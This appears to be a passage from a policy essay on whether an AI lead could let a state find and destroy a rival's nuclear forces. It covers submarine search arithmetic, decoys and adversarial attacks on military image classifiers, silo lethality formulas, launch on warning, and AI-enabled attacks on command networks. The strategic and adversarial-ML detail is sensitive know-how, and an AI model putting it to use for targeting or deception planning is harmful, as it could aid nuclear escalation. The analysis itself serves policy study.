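In Stefanick's example, five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres near their home coast, each in its own zone of 600,000 square kilometres. The hunters know where the zones are. Two attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, search each zone at 10 km/h and detect everything within 10 kilometres. Each pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour, so it needs about 63 days to cover its zone once.

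That would be enough if the targets stayed still. But a moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found a given submarine after t days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63). That chance reaches 95 percent after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180.

The hunters would have to search nearly 290 times as fast to be 95 percent sure of finding all five in a single day. Even if better AI tripled their detection range to 30 kilometres, they would need more than 900 attack submarines instead of ten. The US Navy had 50 in 2022. The example also favours the hunters, since it assumes no false alarms and no interference.

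After finding a submarine, the leader has to keep track of it until it has found all the others. Tracking software links separate detections into a path, and false alarms can produce convincing paths for submarines that don't exist. More sensitive software catches more real submarines but also produces more false alarms. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that if false alarms become too dense, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. Beyond that point, a better algorithm would not help, and the leader would need better sensors or more of them.

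Underwater drones could in principle take turns following each submarine. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call for a replacement from at most 10 kilometres away, which he considers generous because a signal that loud might alert the submarine. Covering 10 million square kilometres of open ocean would then take about 100,000 drones on station, with many more under repair or in transit. Smarter drones would not reduce this number, because it depends on how far they can communicate without being heard. Doubling that distance would cut the number to about 25,000.

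Energy also limits underwater drones. A Chinese study estimated that a large drone with an improved power system could travel for about twelve days at 9.3 km/h, covering 2,780 kilometres, or for little more than a day at 19 km/h, covering 560 kilometres. Missile submarines can stay at sea for months. Pimpale expects AI to solve the piloting problem and suggests powering the drones with small nuclear reactors. Stefanick objects that a reactor-powered drone would need so much quieting that it would approach an attack submarine in size and cost. Cheap automated manufacturing might still make a huge fleet affordable.

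### When the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines

The leading country can avoid most of this searching by following each submarine from the moment it leaves port, as the US Navy did for part of the Cold War. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Long and Green, attributes this partly to geography. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. The Navy placed listening arrays on the seabed there. Differences in temperature and pressure trap sound in a layer of water, where it can travel for hundreds of miles. The arrays gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then closed in. They sometimes followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol, and in 1970 alone American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were trailing.

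The Submarine Force Museum describes one such operation, in March 1978. Intelligence from Norway and from American spy satellites indicated that a Soviet missile submarine was probably about to leave its base. A seabed array off Norway picked it up as it rounded the North Cape, and the USS *Batfish*, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted it in the Norwegian Sea. It required good signal processing, but also a friendly country close to the Soviet base and a submarine much quieter than its target.

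According to the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), the strategy of trailing Soviet submarines depended on three conditions: the submarines had to stay fairly noisy, their crews had to stay unaware of how often they were followed, and the submarines had to keep patrolling in open seas. All three conditions changed, but slowly. According to Stefanick, the CIA had concluded by the 1970s that the Soviet Navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines. The Soviets later built longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay near home. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1985) attributes their new submarines and patrol patterns partly to Western success in hunting the old ones.

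At first, the Americans could track Soviet submarines even when they stayed near home. They brought towed arrays closer to Soviet waters and, as Pimpale recounts, tapped several undersea communication lines. A former commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) explains that this advantage lasted until the mid-1980s, when the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines entered service.

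So the Soviet Navy spent more than a decade exposed to a threat it knew something about, partly because quieter submarines take years to design and build. A country behind in AI today might copy the leader's software in months and still face the same delay. Pimpale expects new submarines to take at least five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design. But the leader would first have to regain its lost advantage in finding submarines. A retired senior naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun, and those submarines are probably noisier than Russia's newest ones. Good tracking also doesn't prove that a strike would have worked, and Long and Green take no position on whether one would have, since Soviet silos and alert procedures were improving at the same time.

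### Protected home waters

Russia and China still keep their missile submarines mainly in seas close to their own coasts, which strategists call bastions. Intruders have a much smaller area to search there, but the laggard can hunt them in turn. If the laggard finds an intruder at an average rate a, and the intruder finds a missile submarine at an average rate b, the chance that the laggard finds the intruder first is a / (a + b). If a is three times b, that chance is three in four. The laggard can raise a by placing more microphones on the seabed.

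An intruder that finds a submarine is still in danger. Stefanick describes a tactic called delousing, in which a missile submarine passes friendly sensors so that they can detect anything following it. The laggard can also use active sonar freely, since it doesn't need to hide the sensors, and it can connect them to shore by cable. In 2017 Chinese state media described a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

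Seabed microphones, mines and patrol aircraft do not need advanced AI. It helps interpret data from a large sensor network, but the laggard can compensate by recording the background noise of its own waters for years and checking its software against the known movements of its own ships. Stefanick therefore expects neural networks to help the defender of a bastion somewhat more than the intruder. A leader's drone would have a better model but less local data, and it would have to work alone or risk revealing itself by communicating.

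The United States instead relies on distance to protect its missile submarines, which patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. That area would take roughly ten times as long to search as the Russian and Chinese bastions. If China had the AI lead, it would have to search whole oceans, probably from space. The United States would know roughly where to look if it led, but it would have to search under attack.

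### Why the forecasts differ so much

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for 20 years or more. Pimpale thinks that a country with a large enough AI advantage could, within two to four years, build a surveillance system that can find them. The forecasts differ partly because they assume different things about AI. Stefanick expects detection technology to improve in parallel on both sides, and he considers AI mainly as a way to classify signals and generate deceptive ones. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right under those assumptions, but imagines AI that speeds up engineering in general and gives one side many years of extra progress.

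At the pace of research that Aschenbrenner expects, 20 years of progress could take two years. The date in Stefanick's forecast would then no longer be a useful guide. His physical arguments would still hold, because magnetic fields would weaken just as sharply with distance and a moving submarine could still slip behind a searcher. Faster progress would also help the trailing country if its own AI were only months behind.

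The optimistic forecast depends on combining sensors. Pimpale says no single technique would be decisive and several would have to work at once. If three kinds of sensor each miss 20 percent of submarines, and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same submarine only 0.8 percent of the time. That is close to the 0.5 percent miss rate a leader would need to be 95 percent sure of destroying all ten submarines in a fleet of ten. But the failures would often coincide. A submarine that goes deep and slows down is harder to detect by laser, wake or sound, and sea ice blocks radar and laser satellites.

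He also doubts that AI would help much in turning a working prototype into many reliable satellites, since a lot of the relevant knowledge is in factory workers' heads.

Other forecasts disagree. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as radar made the skies in the twentieth century. A Hoover Institution report predicts that drones and quantum sensors will matter most in the late 2030s and 2040s, and that the contest between submarines and their hunters will probably continue for decades. The published evidence suggests that a moderate AI lead would help much more against launchers in the open than against submarines. Even that advantage might last only until the laggard covered its roads. To threaten a whole submarine force, the leader would need either a new kind of sensor or a vast number of existing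 ones.

However, published evidence has been misleading before. Long and Green recount that in the 1950s most strategists at RAND, the leading American centre for nuclear analysis, thought the United States could not locate Soviet bomber bases. Meanwhile, American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union and was using their reports to choose targets. A leader today might also be able to find more than outside experts believe, and the laggard would have trouble knowing whether it could.

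## Can a rival with weaker AI still deceive a stronger one?

The laggard can hide its forces on covered roads and in deep water, and it can also mislead the leader with dummy launchers, fake radio traffic and corrupted data. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues that AI will help this kind of deception more than it helps detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming strike.

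### What a fog-of-war machine would do

*Military Deception* (2019), by Geist and Blumenthal, gives an early description of a fog-of-war machine, which is software that plans deception automatically. The software would start from a detailed model of the laggard's own forces, including where each launcher is and how it looks to a radar, a heat camera or a listening post. It would then find the mixture of decoys, false signals and real movements that made the launchers hardest for the enemy's AI to locate, and revise the plan as satellites passed over.

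Some of the technology a weaker rival would need to deceive a stronger one already exists. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fakes while another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. Geist and Blumenthal point out that this technique, known for generating photographs of imaginary faces, could also imitate the sensor readings of a military target. Gary Corn, a former general counsel of US Cyber Command, reports in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* that developers are already using generative AI to create false radar, sound and heat signatures. The weaker rival could also corrupt the data that the stronger side's AI analyzes. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that armed forces' growing reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption a military strategy. The US military already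 uses an AI analysis system, Maven, to help choose targets.

The hider can also make its real weapons look fake. Software that detects fakes has to learn from genuine examples, so Geist and Blumenthal suggest planting signs of fakery in genuine radio traffic. Even a leader that had learned to recognise every decoy would then have trouble, because some real launchers would resemble decoys.

### Why more data may not help

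Military leaders have long expected technology to make deception like this useless. In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that, in the first quarter of the 21st century, it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. That period has passed, and armies can still hide things. In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of Geist's book, Herbert Lin of Stanford University explains the book's two reasons for doubting that bigger computers will fulfil the prediction.

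One reason is that sensor data may be false. To use data of uncertain quality, an analyst needs a theory of which data to discount. The theory has to come from outside the data, because any data supporting it would be just as uncertain.

Even a much better AI can't tell decoys from real launchers if the two look identical in the images it has. Suppose a satellite photographs 40 apparent launchers at a base, and the leader wants to know whether all of them are real or half are dummies. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the photograph equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the photograph is if all 40 are real than if half are dummies. If the dummies look exactly like launchers in that camera's images, the photograph is equally likely either way, so the multiplier is one and the odds don't change, even after a million more such photographs.

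But real dummies are rarely perfect, and the leader has other evidence. If it knows the laggard's factory has built only 20 missiles of that type, it can be fairly sure 20 of the launchers are empty or fake. Geist's argument shows that more data of the same kind can't expose a perfect imitation. It doesn't show how close the laggard can get to one, or how much that would cost.

### Can the laggard make the problem too hard to compute?

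Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems need. To follow launchers, the leader has to decide which sightings belong to the same vehicle. A computer can quickly find the best match between two images, even though there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match 20 vehicles in one with 20 in the other. Matching three or more sets of sightings at once is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every case. Each new sensor rules out some false interpretations, but it also adds sightings to match.

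Lin accepts the theory but gives two reasons why it matters less in practice. First, the theory describes the worst case, and many real situations may be far easier. Someone who knows the terrain and the enemy may be able to show that the worst case won't arise. Second, the leader may be satisfied with an approximate answer. Some methods use a small fraction of the computing and still guarantee a result within a known factor, such as two, of the best one. That guarantee holds only if the designers' simplifying assumptions are right.

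Geography makes it hard for the laggard to force the worst case. A truck in one province can't be the one a satellite saw in another ten minutes earlier, so the leader's software can split the tracking into many small problems that it can solve exactly. To create a hard problem, the laggard would have to keep bringing launchers, decoys and ordinary trucks so close together that many different sets of paths fitted the sightings.

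The laggard has an easier option. It can drive one launcher and 20 identical-looking decoys into a long tunnel and bring them out one at a time. Calculating the odds is then trivial, since each of the 21 vehicles has a 1 in 21 chance of being the launcher, but more computing can't improve on those odds without new evidence. Making the problem intractable is therefore a needlessly complicated way to protect launchers, and the argument about unreliable data matters more to a laggard than the argument about complexity.

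Complexity still makes it harder for the leader to be certain. Lin's approximate answers would suit a commander who benefits from finding most of the enemy's tanks. But a guarantee that the software's overall picture is within a factor of two of the best one doesn't limit how many launchers the software misplaces, so it is too weak for a leader that can't let any launcher survive and needs a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one. Geist and Blumenthal add that fog-of-war machines might find and exploit the situations in which the approximations fail.

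### How many decoys would it take?

The numbers in this example are invented. The laggard has 100 launchers and 20 decoys for each, and the leader's detector flags 95 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the decoys. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 100 decoys, so a flagged object is real about 49 percent of the time. In general, if the detector flags a share d of launchers and a share f of decoys, and there are n decoys per launcher, the chance that a flagged object is real is

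d / (d + nf)

If better AI cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.5 percent, the chance rises to about 90 percent. If the laggard then builds 200 decoys per launcher, the chance falls back to 49 percent. Only the product of the number of decoys per launcher and the false-alarm rate matters, so ten times as many decoys exactly cancel a tenfold cut in false alarms.

A leader with enough weapons could attack all 195 flagged objects. Its bigger problem is the five launchers that the detector didn't flag. It could catch more of them by flagging anything that looks even slightly like a launcher, but it would also flag many more decoys. The table shows how many objects the leader would have to attack in each case, if the detector gives every object a score and the scores of launchers and decoys form two bell curves of equal width.

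| Detector | Decoys per launcher | Targets if it flags 95% of launchers | Targets if it flags 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 195 | 1,100 |
| Tenfold fewer false alarms | 20 | 105 | about 450 |
| Tenfold fewer false alarms | 200 | 195 | about 3,600 |

Decoys are much more valuable when the leader has to destroy nearly every launcher. With 20 decoys per launcher, the better detector almost eliminates wasted shots if the leader can accept five surviving launchers. If the leader must meet the higher standard of fewer survivors, it still has to attack about 450 objects, nearly all within minutes, to destroy 100 launchers. Attacking the extra targets would also kill more people, which would strengthen the taboo that Pimpale expects accurate low-yield weapons to weaken.

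A rival with 100 launchers would have to build 18,000 more decoys to go from 20 to 200 per launcher. At $10,000 each, they would cost $180 million, which a nuclear-armed state could easily afford, but at $1 million each they would cost $18 billion, which might be more than the launchers cost.

The same arithmetic can convert a time lead into a number of decoys. If the leader's AI halves the false-alarm rate every six months, and the laggard's decoys improve at the same pace but six months behind, the leader keeps a twofold advantage, which the laggard can offset by doubling its decoys. Offsetting a one-year lead would take four times as many decoys, and a two-year lead 16 times as many. A laggard that started with 2,000 decoys would need 30,000 more to offset a two-year lead, which would cost $300 million at the low price and $30 billion at the high one. The lead needed for a disarming strike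 therefore depends heavily on the price of a convincing decoy.

Convincing decoys would probably become more expensive as detectors improved. An inflatable truck might fool one generation of detection software, but the next might check for engine heat, radio traffic and tyre marks. At the extreme, the laggard would have to build real launchers without missiles. These could still be worthwhile if the missile and warhead are the expensive part, and a laggard with good AI would be automating the factories that make the launchers.

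### What the laggard knows about its own forces

Lin thinks analysts often overlook that the state with weaker AI still knows its own weapons better than its enemy does. That state can simulate an attack on them and test its countermeasures, while the enemy has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. Lin reports that Geist expects AI to be most useful for this kind of simulation and testing.

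A rival with weaker AI could park a decoy beside a real launcher, photograph both from its own satellites and aircraft, and train a detector on the pictures. It could then alter the decoy until the detector could no longer tell the two apart. The rival would know which pictures showed the real launcher, while the stronger side would have to guess which of its own pictures did. The rival could mislead it by driving decoys around in peacetime as though they were real.

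Weaker AI reduces this advantage. A decoy that fools the laggard's detector may not fool the leader's, and the laggard may not discover the flaw until its own AI catches up. It would then need more time to modify thousands of decoys. It might shorten the delay by testing decoys against the leader's commercial models, if it can get access. However, the leader's military systems would have had extra training on secret data.

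Experiments at RAND suggest that, at least in the laboratory, an attacker can mislead an enemy's model using only a rough substitute for it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, trained a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time, then altered the images to mislead it. Accuracy fell to 8 percent when they used full knowledge of the classifier, and to 18 percent when they designed the changes using a substitute model with different training data and a wrong guess about the classifier's structure. The classifier was simple by today's standards and sorted small pictures of everyday things, so the result is weak evidence of how a modern military system would perform.

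The laggard also needs to know whether the leader has believed the deception. Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post, describes an unusually clear case in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, posing as a soldier in a trench that might already have fallen to the Russians. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an apparent prisoner and starting to check the trench. Their reaction showed that the Russians had heard the call and that they held the position.

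A leader that is quietly tracking launchers would not have to react to decoys. It could also pretend to be fooled, for example by sending aircraft to inspect decoys it had already identified. The laggard could test its decoys against its own AI, but it would have to guess how well they work against the leader's.

### How better AI could expose the deception

A decoy has to match a launcher in every way the leader can measure. Deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information, according to a maxim named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) lists it among ten maxims from a 1981 CIA research project. If the leader makes five independent checks and a decoy has a 50 percent chance of passing each, only about 3 percent of decoys pass all five. If the laggard raises the chance to 90 percent per check, 59 percent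 pass. Small improvements in realism can therefore matter as much as large increases in the number of decoys, as long as the laggard knows what the checks are.

The laggard can only test its decoys against sensors it knows about or can imagine, so a new kind of sensor might catch them. For example, a decoy that matches a launcher's shape, heat and radio signals might still weigh much less, and a ground sensor that picks up the vibration of passing trucks could reveal the difference. A leader far ahead in AI might field several new sensors before the laggard learned that any of them existed. This is probably the best reason to think a big enough lead could defeat decoys.

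After several years of watching, the side with better AI might also learn to recognise real launchers by the support vehicles their crews depend on. The weaker side could send supply trucks to decoys too, or choose some movements at random, but each measure would make every decoy more expensive and require more people, who could be spies.

The fog-of-war machine could be a weak point. To plan the deception, it would need a record of which launchers are real, and whoever stole that record would no longer need a detector that can't be fooled. American doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, calls for central planning to keep every part of a deception consistent, and for strict limits on who knows the plan. A central computer system puts the whole secret in one place. The laggard could avoid this by having local commanders draw lots to decide where the real launchers go, so that no complete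 list existed anywhere. Headquarters would then find it harder to coordinate the deception or protect its own weapons.

### What tests and the war in Ukraine show

Zhang and colleagues also tried to hide a real Jeep from AI image-recognition software by putting printed patterns on it, then filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The patterns had reduced detection almost to zero in a purely digital test, but in the desert they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the design. The researchers estimated that patterns meant to work at much greater distances would have to be at least the size of football fields. Even a pattern that worked 99 percent of the time would let the software identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough to track it.

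Radar was easier to confuse, but only until the detector was retrained. In a simulation, the team added the echoes of foot-wide metal reflectors to radar images of military vehicles, and the detector's score for finding and naming the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56 percent. A pattern that fools a camera doesn't affect radar, so combining sensors would defeat many of these tricks.

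The most effective methods were often crude. Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies speakers from recordings. A sophisticated attack lowered its accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, but simply reducing the recordings' sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. But they did not study decoys, and the detectors they tested are much weaker than today's.

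Retraining helps only if the leader has already noticed the trick. The researchers thought that updating the software could take hours and training people could take weeks, but that noticing the trick would depend on luck and how often somebody checked. A laggard could therefore save some of its best tricks for a crisis, when the leader would have little time to learn from them. Maurin likewise expects imitation signals to work best the first time the leader sees them, because software trained on confirmed examples would learn to label them as fake. But the laggard can't be sure a trick will work if it has never used it against the leader's sensors.

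The largest recent body of evidence on cheap decoys comes from the war in Ukraine. Maurin reports that Russia sends foam and wooden drones alongside its armed ones, each carrying a lens that makes it look like an armed drone on radar. According to media reports, decoys make up half of each swarm. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Ryan and Singer write that Russia uses dozens of decoys almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences.

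These drones only need to fool a radar operator for minutes, though, while a fake launcher might have to withstand months of satellite observation. Ukraine also built interceptor drones for about $2,500 each, so it could afford to shoot at both real drones and fakes without telling them apart. If AI made its weapons cheap enough, a leader could likewise attack both real and fake launchers, and the number of targets in the table would be less of an obstacle. The weapons would still have to reach all the targets before the real launchers fired.

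Maurin has a commercial interest because his company develops decoys, but he acknowledges that he saw people, not automated classifiers, react to a fake call at Pokrovsk, and that the effect on classifiers is still a hypothesis.

Booz Allen, a defence contractor, has tested deception against current AI in computer networks. It gave AI hacking systems two hours to break into networks, some of which contained traps and false information. The best coordinated deception cut the attackers' success by more than 95 percent compared with a network that had none, and simple decoys were less effective. However, Booz Allen is promoting this kind of defence, and a defender largely controls its own computer network but can't control what a missile launcher weighs or how its engine heats the air.

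Larger deceptions have also survived constant surveillance. Before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine gathered troops in neighbouring Sumy, ostensibly to defend it. Russia could watch the area with drones and satellites, but it misjudged what the troops were for. Ryan and Singer use such cases to argue that talk of a "transparent" battlefield is exaggerated. Kursk is better evidence about hiding intentions than about hiding objects, since Russia didn't need to locate every Ukrainian vehicle. A leader planning a disarming strike would care much more about where the rival's launchers were than about what they were for.

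### RAND's assessment of hiding and finding

The broadest recent assessment is RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), which breaks war down into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Burdette and colleagues call it a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment. They recommend that the US military use AI to exploit deception and large numbers of cheap weapons more fully.

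ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports that the study's seven researchers expect AI to leave the fog of war in place and perhaps thicken it. They imagine software that directs swarms of decoys, generates false radio traffic, moves troops while no satellite is overhead and sometimes reveals real forces to add to the confusion. They think a clever hider with cheap decoys could keep confusing a much better-resourced finder. Their argument relies on the history of deception and on the same point about NP-hard problems that Lin qualifies. Geist is one of the seven, so the study doesn't provide independent support for his book.

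The study assumes that the rivals are nearly equal in sophistication. In its air combat example, the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51. The study suggests this is roughly the largest advantage in quality that a side could hope for against a sophisticated rival. In its attrition model, fighting strength rises with the square of numbers, so three times as many aircraft can offset a ninefold advantage in quality. Decoys help the weaker side less, because offsetting a detector that is nine times better takes nine times as many decoys.

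A rival a few months behind fits the study's assumption well. If the leader were several generations ahead, it might have sensors that the rival's engineers had never considered, and the study and the Ukrainian experience would be of little use in predicting whether deception would work.

### Why doubt deters better than a successful lie

The CIA's maxims advise a deceiver to make the victim confident of something false where possible. That can win a battle, but it could make nuclear deterrence fail. If the laggard convinced the leader that 100 decoys were its entire force, the leader might attack them. The real launchers would survive and retaliate, and both countries would suffer the war the launchers were meant to prevent. A laggard that wants to deter should try to keep the leader unsure how many launchers it has failed to find.

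The laggard also has to make sure the leader knows it may be deceived, because a secret deception can save launchers during an attack but can't deter the attack. The laggard might therefore reveal some of its decoys while hiding its best methods, and accept that the leader will learn from the decoys it sees.

Uncertainty would affect the laggard too. Geist and Blumenthal warn that in a world dominated by deception, states could no longer judge the balance between offence and defence, and so would feel less secure. A laggard might not know whether its decoys were working, even if they worked perfectly. In a crisis it might decide to launch on warning instead of trusting them, and a false alarm could then start a war.

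## Does hardening protect silos, bunkers and command networks?

Silos can't be hidden the way submarines and mobile launchers can, so a missile in one survives an attack only if the silo withstands the explosion or the missile is launched before the warhead arrives.

### How accuracy overtook concrete

Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, explains that a nearby nuclear explosion destroys a missile in a silo mainly by shaking the ground around it. Whether one warhead succeeds depends on two distances. R is the farthest from the silo that the warhead can explode and still destroy the missile. C is the typical miss distance, defined so that half of all warheads land within it. The chance of success is

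1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

The formula follows from assuming that shots scatter around the target in a bell curve. The chance that a shot lands farther away than some distance then falls exponentially with the square of that distance. By definition, the chance of landing farther away than C is one half, so the chance of landing farther away than R is 0.5 raised to the power (R/C)².

| R divided by C | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo |
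|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

The distance within which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive power. Halving the miss distance therefore improves the odds as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, and missile builders have been reducing the miss distance for half a century without AI. Snyder calculates that a single warhead from existing American and Russian missiles has an 84 to nearly 100 percent chance of destroying a modern silo. Pimpale describes a secret American study from 1983 which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

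The formula has misled governments before. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system, and simple calculations indicated that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles. Bunn and Tsipis recount how this "window of vulnerability" became the main justification for the MX and Trident II missiles, although the calculations left out substantial uncertainties. Later research cited by Snyder found that the Americans had exaggerated what Soviet missiles could do.

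The formula does not account for missile failures. Suppose a leader aims two warheads, from separate missiles, at each of 100 silos, and each warhead that arrives has a 96 percent chance of destroying its target. The chance of destroying all 100 silos is about 85 percent if every missile works, but 15 percent if one in ten fails. Even perfect accuracy would then raise it only to 37 percent. A leader would therefore gain more by making its missiles more reliable or, as Glaser and Fetter suggested, quickly replacing those that fail, than by using AI to improve their guidance further.

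An attacker may not even need nuclear weapons to destroy silos. Snyder finds that American cruise missiles with conventional explosives could be about as effective against silos as nuclear missiles, because they typically miss by less than three metres. Even on the least favourable assumptions, the larger of the two missiles Snyder modelled has an 80 percent chance of destroying a Russian or Chinese silo. A conventional strike would also avoid breaking the nuclear taboo. But these missiles fly slower than sound and take at least 50 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, so a laggard that detected them would have plenty of time to respond.

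### Launching before the warheads arrive

Since concrete no longer gives much protection, missiles in silos depend on launch on warning. Pimpale divides this into six steps that must happen in order. Sensors gather evidence of a large attack, the evidence reaches the government, the government decides who is attacking and how to respond, the order goes out, crews carry it out, and the missiles fly far enough away to be safe from the incoming warheads. A long delay at any step could prevent many of the missiles from leaving.

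In a 2006 article that Pimpale draws on, Lieber and Press expected the Russian government to need at least 15 minutes to take in the information and decide. Against a land-based missile with a half-hour flight, that leaves up to 15 minutes for everything else. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could reach even a target far inland in about 10 minutes, so the warheads would land before the government had decided.

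Those 10 minutes have been available to attackers for decades. Pimpale thinks defeating launch on warning depends less on AI than any other part of a disarming strike. It is still hard, because the leader would need an unusual number of submarines near the laggard's coast, and the laggard could go on high alert if it discovered one. The Soviet Union feared a surprise attack enough to run an intelligence operation, Ryan, that looked for subtle signs of American preparations.

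The leader also can't know whether the laggard would launch on warning. An American presidential directive of 1981 said that Soviet planners should be left with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". American officials nevertheless intended to wait for explosions before firing missiles, and a White House official described this as policy in 1997. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate, but Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows a response to reliable information about a massive launch. China is building the satellites and radars it would need, and a Chinese military text describes firing before enemy warheads land. Pimpale suspects that all three countries would probably still wait for at least one explosion, but a leader considering a strike couldn't rely on that.

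A laggard that fears the leader's AI could rely more on launch on warning, which requires good sensors and disciplined crews but no frontier AI. This would make an accidental war more likely. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and officers briefly took it for Soviet jamming. Around 1980 President Carter's national security adviser was a minute away from telephoning him about hundreds of incoming missiles when a second call reported a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as a missile launch. AI might help both sides recognise such errors more quickly, but there would still be almost no data from real attacks to train it on.

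### Why the deepest bunkers survive

Depth protects a command bunker better than concrete protects a silo. Lalwani says in the 80,000 Hours interview that some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. A warhead that explodes at or near the surface sends much of its energy into the air. The rest spreads through a volume of rock that grows with the cube of the distance, and the shock weakens as it travels. As with silos, the destructive distance grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power, so if the laggard digs twice as deep, the leader needs a bomb about eight times as powerful.

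Pimpale is less sure that 700 metres is enough. He estimates that an earth-penetrating bomb the United States designed and then cancelled could have destroyed bunkers 480 to 850 metres down, depending on the tunnel lining. At least one Russian site is reportedly deeper than that. Existing designs for such bombs are also so heavy that a bomber would have to carry them through the laggard's air defences.

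Better AI would help little with either problem. As Winter-Levy points out, the leader already knows where the fixed bunkers are. He expects AI to be more useful for tracking mobile and airborne command posts.

A bunker protects only the people inside it, and a government taken by surprise would probably be somewhere else. Anyone inside also has to communicate with the missile crews, and they can't do that with antennas buried under 700 metres of rock.

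### Could better AI disable a command network?

Pimpale thinks an attacker could probably delay launch orders to submarines and mobile launchers, but doubts that it could cut off silos if the defender had prepared. Buried cable is cheap, and with enough separate cables, destroying the silos would cost the attacker less than destroying the cables. Pimpale knows of no country that has built a deeply buried network only for nuclear orders, but a country that trails in AI and fears a strike could build one without any advanced AI.

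A lead in AI might matter sooner for attacks through software than anywhere else, because they would need no new satellites or interceptors. Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree about much of the disarming strike, but both think AI could help most directly with this part. Command networks contain a lot of old software that almost certainly has undiscovered flaws, and AI has become very good at finding flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, more than 100 companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

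Nuclear command networks are harder targets than hospitals or water plants. Many have an air gap, meaning they aren't connected to the internet. An air gap isn't complete protection, since the Stuxnet worm spread to computers behind air gaps, but it makes the network difficult for the leader to explore. A laggard that notices an intruder can also repair the flaw the intruder used. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker would probably need access for a long time, and that discovery could set off the crisis the attacker hoped to avoid, because the intrusion would look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The leader also couldn't test its attack on the real network beforehand.

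The laggard's best protection is probably redundancy. States send orders over several networks that use different frequencies and software, and some equipment isn't digital. An order has to get through on only one network, so the leader would have to disable all of them.

Redundancy also makes the laggard's own AI more valuable. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each of five networks has ten flaws that the leader's AI can find, and the leader can disable a network if even one of its flaws remains. If the laggard's AI finds and repairs each flaw with probability f, the chance that a given network still has a flaw is 1 − f^10, and the chance that all five do is (1 − f^10)^5.

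| Share of flaws the laggard repairs | Chance that a given network still has one | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 57% |
| 90% | 65% | 12% |
| 95% | 40% | 1% |

A laggard whose AI finds 95 percent of what the leader's AI can find still defends any single network poorly, but it is almost certain to keep at least one of the five working. At 80 percent, the leader has a better than even chance of taking down all five. These results depend heavily on the networks being different. If they all run the same program, one flaw could let the leader into all of them, and its chance of success would be much closer to the figure in the middle column.

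The laggard can also give its AI the complete source code for its command systems and as many test machines as it likes, an advantage the table doesn't include. The leader's AI may be more capable, but it may have to work from stolen fragments of that code. However, repairing a flaw in a nuclear command system takes longer than finding it. Engineers have to test the repair on equipment that must never fail, and some of the equipment may be too old to repair.

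### Two discoveries from 2026

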